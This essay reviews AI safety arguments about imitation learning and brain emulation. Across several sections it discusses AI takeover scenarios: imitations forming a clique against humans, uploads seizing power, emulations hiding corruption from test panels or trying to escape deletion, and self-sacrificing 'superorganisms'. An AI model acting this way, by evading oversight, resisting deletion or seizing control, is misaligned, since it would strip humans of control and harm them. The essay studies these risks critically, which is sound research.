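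Other examples resemble the doctored panda. An AI might invent entertainments much more addictive than today's video games. In trying to learn what its users most want, it might find whatever triggers their wanting most strongly, which may not be something they would choose on reflection. It could also respond to a user's request with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

AIs could also manipulate people on purpose, perhaps on behalf of other people. Dai thought that the attackers would have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now does what the attacker wants, and a machine can learn from that score. Defence has no comparable score, since nobody has a simple test that separates manipulation from useful information. You could protect yourself by refusing to talk to anyone, but your moral development would suffer.

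Dai concluded that designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that a growing team of humans and AIs stays safe. They should also use AI to repair human failings. AI could support the safeguards people already have, such as moral reflection, or power could pass from "probably unsafe humans" to AIs designed for safety from the ground up. The second option is close to Dietrich's proposal, but doesn't call for human extinction. However, someone would have to define a safe set of values, and the main reason for copying people was to avoid that task.

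Dai's analogy drew some good objections. One commenter thought that reflection was dangerous and that instinct guarded against it. For example, a grand theory of society may imply that you should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while you feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that people also learned their instincts from a narrow range of cases, and that those instincts are no use for judging the creatures in the computer game, but later suggested treating instinct and explicit reasoning as checks on each other.

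Another researcher thought that this pair of checks made people much more robust than image classifiers. A person can notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. Dai conceded part of this but pointed out that instinct and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. One can also produce such a confident judgment that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where people got past both checks using only human powers of persuasion.

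A third commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken if they are the standard by which we judge mistakes. The usual answer is to compare a person's present reactions with what they would endorse after careful thought, though that standard is hard to define precisely. We don't need to settle this question to decide whether to copy someone. If a cult persuades someone to poison a reservoir, that person is dangerous to the people who drink from it, whichever theory of the cultist's true values is correct.

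The weaknesses are real, but their extent is uncertain. Dai suspected that they are more than occasional bugs, and that humans behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. The examples show only that people behave terribly in some situations, which history had already shown. Dai later said that it would be good to see empirical evidence of how serious the problem is, and the argument did lack that evidence.

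Even the modest version is a problem for Cohen's design, in which the real humans take over whenever the imitator is unsure what they would do. That protects against an imitator that guesses wrongly in a strange situation, but the situation may be strange for the humans too. If they have never had to decide the fate of a million digital creatures, the decision they make may still be a bad one.

### A hostile clique

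A LessWrong commenter called shminux objected more bluntly to Cohen's 2019 proposal, writing in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that imitating humans is "both hard and dangerous". Shminux argued that people are fairly benign as long as they don't have much more power than others, but that people in unusual circumstances and groups that gain power quickly come into conflict with others, or even with humanity as a whole. Shminux guessed that Cohen meant to copy people while they were mostly harmless and then add computing power, and predicted that such imitations would soon become a clique hostile to actual humans.

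It's plausible that people behave worse when nobody can stop them, but much less obvious that the imitations would side with each other against humans. A faithful copy of a woman who loves her sister would love the sister too, and would have no special fondness for a copy of a stranger. Shminux gave no reason why being made of software would outweigh those feelings. People do form factions over less, and copies that shared a workplace and a grievance might well form one, but a war between copies and originals doesn't follow just from powerful people being dangerous.

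Dai's question about imitated managers who develop ambitions applies even to a single manager acting without a clique. A manager with strong ideals might decide that the world would be better run by someone with those ideals. Cohen proposed asking what the real humans would do when the system called them in, and choosing well-adjusted ones. When Dai then asked why 7 billion imitations with the collective ability to take over the world weren't a potential catastrophe, Cohen replied that he thought they could be controlled.

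The system's operators would have total surveillance, decide what each imitation saw, and be able to reward or punish it easily. Making an imitation happy would take only a little computing time. Cohen called this "a dictator's dream" and meant it as a reason for optimism. He compared controlling the imitations to maintaining a power structure over a vast number of humans, a problem he thought history had shown to be solvable. He argued that an imitation would have to be very different from a human to rebel when the work was manageable and everyone was pretty happy.

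This isn't very convincing about humans, since comfortable people, including well-paid generals, have plotted many coups. Dai replied that people had never found a very robust solution, and that Cohen's plan might start a war the operators couldn't be sure of winning. Dai also pointed out that the plan could corrupt the values of the human operators, who would have to rule over billions of human-like minds.

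Cohen's better defence was that modelling a human as completely indifferent to human life would be a very large error, so a roughly accurate imitation of a decent person should retain some concern for people. Humans also tend to pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and an imitation should inherit that too. These are good reasons to doubt that the imitations would kill everyone, but they have little bearing on whether the imitations would be willing to give up power once they had it. Dai remained "pretty skeptical", but was about as sceptical of every other approach to AI safety at the time, and thought that human imitation might deserve a place in a portfolio of approaches.

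The exchange left a problem for Cohen's own test. Suppose the imitator becomes unsure whether to obey the government or overrule it, and asks the household to decide. Billions of imitations may then help carry out the household's choice. The well-adjusted people at the keyboard would therefore have enormous power, and the question of what they would do with it raises shminux's objection again.

### Does power corrupt?

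If power reliably makes people worse, choosing someone who is nice now won't be enough. In his 2007 essay *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of why it might. A young man in an ancestral tribe sincerely believes that the chief is greedy and that he himself would rule for everyone's benefit. His sincerity wins him allies. Once he is chief, he finds reasons to take more food and more wives, and he leaves more descendants than a chief who kept his promises. Evolution could therefore favour people who are honest idealists while they seek power and become selfish once they have it, without ever planning a betrayal.

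If this is right, interviewing candidates for copying is nearly useless. The young man would pass any interview, even with a lie detector. Recording his behaviour for years before he became chief wouldn't help either, because the disposition would not have shown itself. A brain emulation would still carry it, and so might an imitation good enough to predict how he would change. But Yudkowsky's story explains a pattern without showing how common or strong it is. Eleven years later, the story evidently didn't stop him from thinking that Christiano and Shulman would hand back the keys to the universe.

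Experiments can at least test whether a small amount of power makes people behave slightly worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), had people play leaders in a game with real money. Each leader chose how much they and their followers would receive, and some options gave the leader more while shrinking the group's total. The researchers varied the number of followers and how much freedom the leader had in choosing payouts. Among 478 participants, having more followers and having more freedom each led to more of these antisocial choices. In a second study, with 240 participants, people who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but power still led them to make more antisocial choices.

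That last finding is bad news for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by copying honest people. But Katherine DeCelles and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring and fair are to their sense of self. In their laboratory experiment, about 100 students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then chose how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool that would run out if people took too many. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took around 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took around 7.5 and those with a strong one around 5.5.

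On this evidence, power makes selfish people more selfish and conscientious people less selfish. Cohen's advice to choose well-adjusted people would then be sensible, provided a questionnaire can identify them. The two results concern different traits, honesty and moral identity, and come from different games, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Still, they would lead a designer to conflicting conclusions about whom to copy.

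Neither experiment comes close to testing how people behave with great power. Writing an essay about feeling powerful gives you no power, and psychologists have had trouble replicating many effects that depend on such mild prompts. Bendahan's leaders had real power, but only over a few people's pay for an afternoon. It would be a leap to infer that someone would overthrow a government because they took one extra point out of ten, or that they wouldn't because they took 5.5. The experiments do support the suspicion that good behaviour without power is an unreliable guide to behaviour with it, and that people differ in how they respond to power.

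### The argument from the human record

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A machine that took control and then let everyone die would therefore differ from humans in both respects, and would be an extremely poor imitation of any of them. Cohen and Hutter therefore think anyone telling a story that ends in extinction should be "extremely careful" to justify every step.

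The first half is weak, for the reason that commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum gave: nobody has ever had the opportunity. A little arithmetic shows how weak it is. Let N be the number of people who have ever lived, which is roughly 100 billion. Let q be the chance that any one of them gets a real opportunity to take over the world, and p the chance that a person with the opportunity takes it. If we treat people as independent, the probability that history contains no world dictator is

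(1 − qp)^N

If q is zero, this equals 1 for every value of p, so we would see the same history whether one person in a thousand would seize the world or nine in ten would. The huge number of people who have failed to take over the world is therefore not evidence of how many would have liked to.

Defenders of the argument have tried to estimate p in other ways. One pointed out on the same forum that extra money matters less the more you have. A random person given 10 million dollars, the defender argued, would probably buy some index funds and relax, not gamble it all for a chance at 10 trillion, the sort of sum that would help someone to control humanity. A good imitator would be equally easy to satisfy. The critic agreed that people don't like to take huge risks for extra wealth, but thought that many would accept 10 trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they could simply have it.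 The critic would be surprised if this were true of fewer than one person in ten. Neither had data on this. An AI might also find the gamble much less risky than a human would, in which case a human's caution about bad odds wouldn't restrain it.

The defender also argued that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would be wary of gaining it suddenly, and that many imitators would exist and keep each other in check. The critic replied that this would make imitators safe because they are weak, not because they have good motives. This seems right, and it is a particular problem for Cohen's earlier plan. A few imitations employed as accountants may well be weak enough to be safe, but the plan would deploy seven billion of them to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and a group that powerful could not rely on weakness for its safety.

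People who have held enormous power over particular countries are a biased sample of humans. Some of them killed millions, but people who badly want power are more likely to end up with it. Stalin's career shows that humans can be catastrophically unsafe with power, but it is very little evidence of what an accountant who never wanted power would do in his place. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because even Stalin needed generals and policemen who might have turned on him, while a person with a billion obedient copies might not need anyone else.

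The second half of Cohen and Hutter's argument is much stronger. It doesn't depend on opportunity in the same way, because we know a lot about what people care about. Almost everyone has family or friends they want to keep alive, and even a vain tyrant needs people to admire him. Dietrich is an unusual exception. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, he argued that developing intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be the best thing that could happen to humans. But recommending extinction in a philosophy magazine is very different from carrying it out. A faithful copy of a randomly chosen person would almost certainly not want everyone dead.

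But a copy could cause a catastrophe without causing extinction. It could rule the world for a thousand years, imprison its opponents and impose its religion on everyone else, and Cohen and Hutter's argument gives no reason to think this unlikely. Even the defender on the forum conceded that there would be a significant risk of tyranny if a random human suddenly gained control over all of humanity. That is a big concession, because most people would count tyranny as misaligned.

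The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Cohen and Hutter put it on the critics because they regard human behaviour as a fundamentally safe target. That is fair for extinction but not for the abuse of power, where the two sides dispute whether the target is safe. The critics haven't shown that most decent people would become tyrants, and some of them would probably admit that. But someone who proposes to give a copy control over the world needs better evidence than the critics' failure to prove that it would go badly. The best evidence would be that the person had once held great power and voluntarily given it back, as George Washington did when he resigned his command in 1783, but very few living people have done anything like that.

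## Would an emulated brain stay as safe as its original?

Suppose researchers scanned the brain of someone who had held great power and given it back, then ran a perfect emulation of it. The copy would start with exactly her motives. The critics' second premise, that a faithful copy keeps the human's flaws, is almost reassuring here, because the copy would keep her virtues too. If even this copy could become dangerous, then choosing a good person and copying her accurately isn't enough to ensure safety.

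A perfect emulation of the woman's brain starts in the same state as her brain and has the same f, Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for how a brain gets from one state to the next. But the emulation runs on a computer, so it won't receive the same inputs she does. Its later states depend on those inputs, so even a perfect copy can develop into a different person than she does.

### Why many researchers wanted uploads first

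Most people who worried about this still preferred uploads to an AI built from scratch. Yudkowsky reported that everyone at the workshops following the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, wished uploads could come first. Anna Salamon gave the usual reason in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. An emulation is a "relatively known quantity" with human values, whereas an AI built from scratch could value almost anything, and most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us. But she said only that emulations would "maybe" care about keeping us around, and she illustrated the downside with a picture of marching soldiers.

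Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly everything), emulated researchers can design it sooner. She valued emulation mainly as a way to do safety work. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before its nearest rival. If the leader in a race to AGI had a similar lead and could run emulations a thousand times faster than brains, its emulated researchers would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures.

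Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted emulations first, because psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in human minds and because brains tolerate small errors. He also expected most people to prefer uploading someone more ethical than themselves. He doubted that the first emulations would take over, because the world already has seven billion human-level minds and none has taken over. Like Cohen and Hutter's argument, this one is weak because humans can't quickly make a thousand copies of themselves, as an emulation could.

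### What changes when the person doesn't

The simplest change to an emulated brain is to run it faster. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a colleague's reply feels like a week. A calendar year feels like a thousand, and nobody knows what a decent person is like after that long. Cole Wyeth (2025), in a recent defence of uploading called *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts that a copy could turn against its original if someone ran it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. Wyeth thinks competent builders would avoid this. A commenter replied that even a sane copy would drift away from its original's values if it ran fast, just as people's values change over ten years of ordinary life. Wyeth answered that we usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since the people doing the endorsing already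 have the new values. That seems right, because a copy that had gradually come to see humans as pets would also endorse the change.

Copying creates conflicts that no human has faced. Even a decent woman has never had to deal with a copy of herself who has an equally good claim to her house, savings and husband. Wyeth imagines an original who forces an emulation to work constantly without reward, until it breaks out and steals back what it considers its own life. Copying could also make death seem trivial, so that a manager who deletes forty willing copies of herself every evening may eventually find it easier to delete someone who objects.

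Editing is different because it alters f itself. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program too tangled to improve neatly. Engineers could still improve it as evolution did, by trying variations, and then copy whatever worked. But trial and error preserves only what the engineers test for. If they test for output, an edit that removes the guilt that makes someone stop work to help a friend will count as a success. The resulting callousness is introduced misalignment, because the original did feel guilty.

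Eth expects emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into people they don't want to be. This reluctance should help against one drastic edit, but less against a hundred small ones, because each edit slightly changes the person who decides on the next. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested trying each enhancement on a few emulations while a panel of unenhanced ones looked for signs of corruption. The panel might still miss a subtle change, or the enhanced emulations might hide it.

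An emulation could have a virtual body, but it needn't get tired, ill or old, and it might live a thousand times faster than its family. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and "disconnected from humanity". Much ordinary decency depends on having people around who would notice its loss. A man's wife will tell him if he is becoming callous, but a copy of him running a thousand times faster could spend more than two years becoming callous in one of her days. This is conjecture, and builders could reduce the problem by running whole communities of emulations at the same speed.

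Sudden power is another risk, since it made even fairly honest people behave worse in Bendahan's experiments. An emulation with enough obedient copies might also no longer be restrained by the need to keep allies happy. Power over emulations is dangerous too. One of Wyeth's commenters feared that owners of private servers full of emulations could do anything to them undetected, and pointed out that the emulations couldn't rise up as citizens can against a government. Wyeth concedes that torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original.

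These arguments don't show that a good person's copy would become corrupt, but researchers could test an emulation to find out. They could give the copy a convincing simulated presidency and watch it for ten simulated years, which would take less than four days at a thousand times normal speed. They could then restore the saved copy, which would remember nothing of the test, and try another temptation. This might expose even Yudkowsky's young chief, who becomes selfish only after he wins. Although the simulation would have to fool a clever person who knew that uploading was possible, and the researchers would be deceiving and deleting people, the tests would give us far better evidence than we have about any living politician.

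### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a population of emulations could become dangerous even if no individual changed. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argued that competition would favour such groups because they could copy and delete members much more freely.

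For example, people work far better when fresh than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thought this might increase productivity several times over on jobs that take less than an hour. An emulation that wanted to go on living would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

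Training offers larger gains. A company could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, keep those that performed best, delete the rest, and repeat the process with copies of the ones it kept. It could also try software changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic alterations. Shulman expected most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and the company could copy the improved versions as often as it liked.

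As long as an emulation earns more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the rent. Less productive emulations then can't earn enough to keep running. Suppose emulations that accept deletion do three times as much work on the same hardware as those that refuse, and each group buys new hardware in proportion to its earnings. If the accepting group starts with 1% of the hardware, it has about 70% after five rounds.

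Such people wouldn't have to be very strange. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. Others might fear death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about each other, because if she expects to become both B and C and values them equally, she does best if each of them values the other as much as itself.

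A government could ban all this, but Shulman thought economies of emulations might double within weeks, so a country with a ban could quickly fall behind. It might also lose a war. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism would consider it no worse than a normal day's deletions and use the spoils of war to build new hardware for replacements.

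This could override human values in two ways. One superorganism with objectionable aims might take over the world. Or many superorganisms might compete so hard that they adopted every edit that raised output, including ones that made them less sane or less humane, until their descendants valued nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. Even if the first emulations were all decent people, selection would change which of their traits became common, and the edits would add new ones.

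The same tools could also produce unusually trustworthy workers. An employer could test one saved emulation exhaustively, put it in staged situations, inspect its software for signs of disloyalty, and then use copies of that exact state. If each copy agreed to be deleted after a short period, its values would have no time to drift. Shulman thought such copies could staff a police force that either protected a liberal democracy or made a totalitarian state permanent.

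Shulman also suggested a way to enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other. Inspection teams would include emulations loyal to each side, and any member could alert the world to a violation. They would communicate only in short public messages, and their operators would regularly restore them to an earlier state so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. His main advice was to select, test and educate the early emulations carefully, since their values might shape everything that followed.

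### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping values shared on a large scale takes a lot of resources. The parts of one brain share values closely, the members of a firm less so, and the citizens of a nation less still. Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that every copy could easily store. In a real mind, values may be mixed up with everything else, so copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to want different things. Detecting and removing those differences could take a lot of work.

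Restoring every copy to the same saved state would prevent the drift, but it would also erase what the copies had learned. Suppose one copy spends a year becoming a good tax lawyer and another becomes a good surgeon. There may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both skills. A superorganism could keep both and accept that their values might diverge, or delete both and lose their skills. Hanson also thought that because evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

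Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits. A copy could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers long lived with a similar threat, starvation, without merging into a superorganism. Hanson accepted that the workers in one trade might all be copies of the same highly trained person, and so might cooperate a little better, but he saw no reason why this should extend to a whole civilisation.

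Hanson is persuasive about that, but no family or nation has been able to restore its members from a backup, so their record may understate how well a superorganism would hold together. Some jobs also require very little learning, so a police force of identical officers, restored every morning, might be stupid in some ways and still very hard to overthrow. Hanson's market would select people too. Eth takes from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* the prediction that most emulations would be patient, careful and hard-working, and perhaps more trustworthy and law-abiding than we are. That is encouraging, but an employer gains little from an emulation's kindness to humans outside the computer. Eth admits that market forces would probably outweigh any early effort to upload especially ethical people.

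### The second transition

Even after emulations existed, somebody could still build an AI from scratch. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered three supposed advantages of getting emulations first: we would understand their abilities better, they would inherit human values, and the change might happen more slowly. He had doubts about each. We know what people can do, but not what modified people can do. Preserving someone's values may require a more accurate emulation than preserving their ability to work. And it isn't clear why emulation should arrive any more gradually.

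Bostrom also thought that AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so a world that starts with emulations faces two dangerous transitions. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the first, and p₂ is the chance in the second for a world that survives the first, the total risk is

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk, and help from emulations would cut this to 20%. If emulation itself carries a 10% risk, the total is 28%, slightly better than going straight to AI. If it carries 15%, the total is 32%, which is worse. Nobody can estimate these risks nearly that precisely. Bostrom thought emulations would probably make the AI transition safer, partly because they would be fast and numerous enough to narrow the gap between themselves and the AI. But he found the overall comparison very unclear, and thought emulation looked attractive only to someone quite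 pessimistic about humans managing AI by themselves. Eth replied that clever, ethical emulations are the people we would want working on AI, and that if they can't make it safe, we are even less likely to. This is a good argument that emulations would lower the risk from AI, but it doesn't settle how risky emulation itself would be.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. With less confidence, they also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the world would then start with more emulations.

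More recent estimates suggest that the first emulations would be slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the mid-2040s as the earliest expert forecast for emulating a human brain, assuming that AGI doesn't come first. Most such forecasts mean only a few seconds of simulation. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most about five times faster than a brain. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would allow twenty years of thought instead of four thousand. A few slow, expensive copies would be easier to supervise, but they would also do much less of the safety work people wanted them for.

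Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that the danger depends on computer security. If owners can protect their computing time from thieves, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise international politics, and openness might make matters worse. Poor security would also undermine the choice of a good person to emulate, because anyone who stole the copy could edit it.

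### Brain-inspired AI

Yudkowsky said that the workshop participants were worried about the research needed to make accurate uploads, not about whether such uploads would be trustworthy. Neuroscientists might learn enough to build an AI that used some of the brain's methods, often called neuromorphic AI, long before they could emulate a particular person. Such an AI would have neither a human upbringing nor accurately copied human emotions. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom similarly expected a cruder form of emulation to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone perfected the technology, and brain-inspired AI to come even earlier.

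This would be introduced misalignment. The humans whose brains the researchers studied may all have been kind, but the AI would lack their kindness because the researchers would be copying how people learn and leaving out what they care about. Choosing a better person to study wouldn't change that. Eth pictures safety as a J-shaped curve. An AI built from scratch is moderately safe, one loosely based on the brain is less safe because it is messy and has no built-in compassion, and a full emulation is the safest because, although it is also messy, it has that compassion.

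Researchers might come to understand the dangerous parts of the brain first. In a LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, so researchers who understood one patch would understand much of the rest. Our innate drives, including compassion, depend on a few thousand small, peculiar groups of neurons elsewhere. Neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all at that rate would take centuries. The commenter therefore wanted to speed up connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, hoping to find the relevant groups sooner.

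The post opposes research aimed at full emulation. It argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because AI developers would use the partial results. Emulation researchers might also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. The result could behave just like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as its non-human learning methods took effect. Even so, the post accepts that a true emulation would probably be worth its risks, given the danger from other kinds of AI. Salamon had raised the same difficulty in her talk. Faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons help both emulation and brain-like AI, and she didn't know which they would help more.

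### Uploading without a scanner

Wyeth proposed training an emulation by imitation, since the brain scanners needed to copy a person directly were lacking. A system trained from scratch would predict a person's actions with the help of detailed recordings of their brain. At first it could almost read each decision off the recording. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that it had to work out how the person decides. Wyeth expected a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original, and thought near-perfect alignment between the two was possible for some people. Wyeth also suspected that it is very hard to build an agent that is smarter than you and aligned with you unless it contains an emulation of you.

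The arguments above concern alignment with one person, but an upload aligned with that person may not be aligned with everyone else. *3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong, states that uploads aren't aligned with humans or with each other because humans aren't aligned with other humans. One of Wyeth's commenters recalled meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The commenter was just as worried about otherwise decent believers who want to control how everyone else lives. Wyeth answered that there should be at least ten uploads, and eventually perhaps one of everybody, so that the others could band together against any sociopaths, as people do now.

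Wei Dai still feared that people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or would do nothing terrible but waste most of what the future could offer. An emulation, like its original, might lack the ability or the inclination to work out what it ought to want. When Wyeth suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence, Dai replied that this would probably select far too many atheists, and that many people would oppose the project because the uploads didn't represent them. Dai called uploading carefully chosen people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier" than pausing AI until people understood how to solve philosophical problems reliably, and then building an assistant that was extremely good at philosophy. Wyeth liked the idea of a pause but wasn't sure people could make the necessary progress in philosophy.

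Dai also asked why the first uploads would upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth couldn't guarantee that they would, but said that if Wyeth were one of them, Wyeth would probably upload many rationalists next (people from the community around LessWrong) and would not take sole control of the world. Wyeth no doubt meant this, but sincere intentions may not survive gaining power, as with Yudkowsky's young chief.

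## What an imperfect imitation gets wrong

An emulated brain would begin as an accurate copy of a person, but an imitator that learns from recorded behaviour never quite becomes one, because the records leave things out and the machine can't always do what the person did. The critics' third premise is that such a copy may be worse than the person. It may just be clumsier, or it may be competent but have aims the person never had. The second possibility is much more alarming and much harder to establish.

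### The robot that always fails

Christiano worried that a machine might copy a person's failures, and gave an example in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

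We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly every time, but the person never does that, so a robot scored on similarity gets no credit for it. If the score is how often the robot does the same thing as the person, stacking slowly matches 0% of the time and failing matches 5% of the time. If the score depends on fooling a judge, a slow stack immediately shows the judge that this is the robot, while a collapse doesn't.

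KL divergence, the measure Cohen used to bound his imitator's error, gives the same answer. Let r(x) be the probability that the robot produces outcome x, and h(x) the probability that the human does. The divergence of the robot from the human is

D(robot ‖ human) = Σ r(x) ln[r(x) / h(x)]

If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the human is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand attempts, the sum includes 0.001 × ln(0.001/0), which is infinite. By this measure, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time.

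We could instead swap the robot and the human in the formula. This is the direction that matters in behavioural cloning, because its penalty averages over what the human did. The human stacks the blocks quickly 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the sum includes 0.95 × ln(0.95/0) and is infinite whatever else the robot does. The measure therefore can't distinguish a robot that always succeeds slowly from one that always fails. Suppose the robot could stack quickly once in a million attempts. The divergence would be about 12.93 nats if it failed the rest of the time, and about 12.96 if it divided the rest equally between failing and stacking slowly, so failing would still score slightly better.

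A dropped block matters little, but the same arithmetic applies to more dangerous tasks. Suppose a surgeon operates quickly and well 95% of the time and cuts an artery the other 5%, while a robot can operate well only by going slowly. The robot's best imitation of the surgeon is to cut the artery every time. Imitation has then raised the frequency of a human mistake from 5% to 100%.

Christiano concluded that real imitation doesn't guarantee that the machine will do only what its user would do. We shouldn't want that guarantee, since the useful behaviour here is something the user never does. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximisation, for example by having a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But he wanted to avoid some of the problems of maximisation, so he thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

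Cohen wasn't very worried by the blocks. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, he accepted that an imitator could fail like this if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly. Otherwise, he thought, it would learn whatever human behavior it could. He called the complaint that we really want the machine to solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI". His answer works better for typing than for controlling a robot arm, because any computer can produce the same keystrokes as a person. Still, a learner may be too weak to work out a good programmer's best code but easily learn to imitate the same programmer's sloppy code.

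### Small errors that grow

Even a machine that can do everything the person does will sometimes slip, and one slip can cause more. Suppose a clone has learned to write a line of zeros by repeating the previous symbol. Once in 10,000 symbols it slips and writes a 1, which it then repeats until it slips again. On average, a line of 100 symbols will contain about 0.5 wrong symbols, but a line of 1,000 will contain about 47, nearly a hundred times as many errors in a line ten times as long.

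Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general worst case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator encounters, and T the number of steps in the task. If each step can cost at most 1, then

clone's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + T²ε

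The number of steps a clone spoils can grow with the square of the task's length, T, because the clone has T chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.0001 per step, the clone can spoil up to 1 step on average in a 100-step task and up to 100 in a 1,000-step task. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a clone on the expert's records. Then they let the clone act, note the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add these answers to the records, train a new clone on everything, and repeat. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, for example, when a clone drifts towards the edge of the track, the expert shows how to steer back, and the next clone trains on that correction.

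DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clones themselves get into. Here u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A kart can get back on the track, but if an imitation leaks the design of a deadly virus, no expert can undo it. DAgger also has to let the clone make mistakes before the expert can say what it should have done, which is acceptable in a video game but not when a mistake could be irreversible.

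*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain behavioural cloning often isn't inherently worse than methods like DAgger on long tasks, contrary to what researchers had long believed. The older analysis counted how often the clone chose a different action from the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic penalty, which engineers now use in practice, and looked at whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a run has T steps, each scored between 0 and 1, and ρ is the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the run. The clone's average total score is then at most Tρ below the demonstrator's, because the clone loses nothing in a run where it never departs. They proved that ρ falls as the number of demonstrations rises, and that it needn't increase with the length of the run.

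Suppose ρ is 0.01. Over 100 steps the extra cost is at most 1, the same as before. Over 1,000 steps it is at most 10, whereas the old formula with a fixed error rate gave a limit of 100. The old formula is still correct, but a clone trained with the logarithmic penalty on longer runs has a lower error rate per step than people had assumed.

The proof assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, which people don't. Foster and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, and that consulting the demonstrator during training doesn't always prevent this. They also tested clones on a simulated walking robot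 and an Atari game. The clones did no worse on longer runs after scores were scaled for length, but the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people.

A more basic limitation of this theory for the safety debate is that it measures only how much the clone's mistakes worsen its performance, not whether the clone has acquired aims of its own.

### How exact is exact enough?

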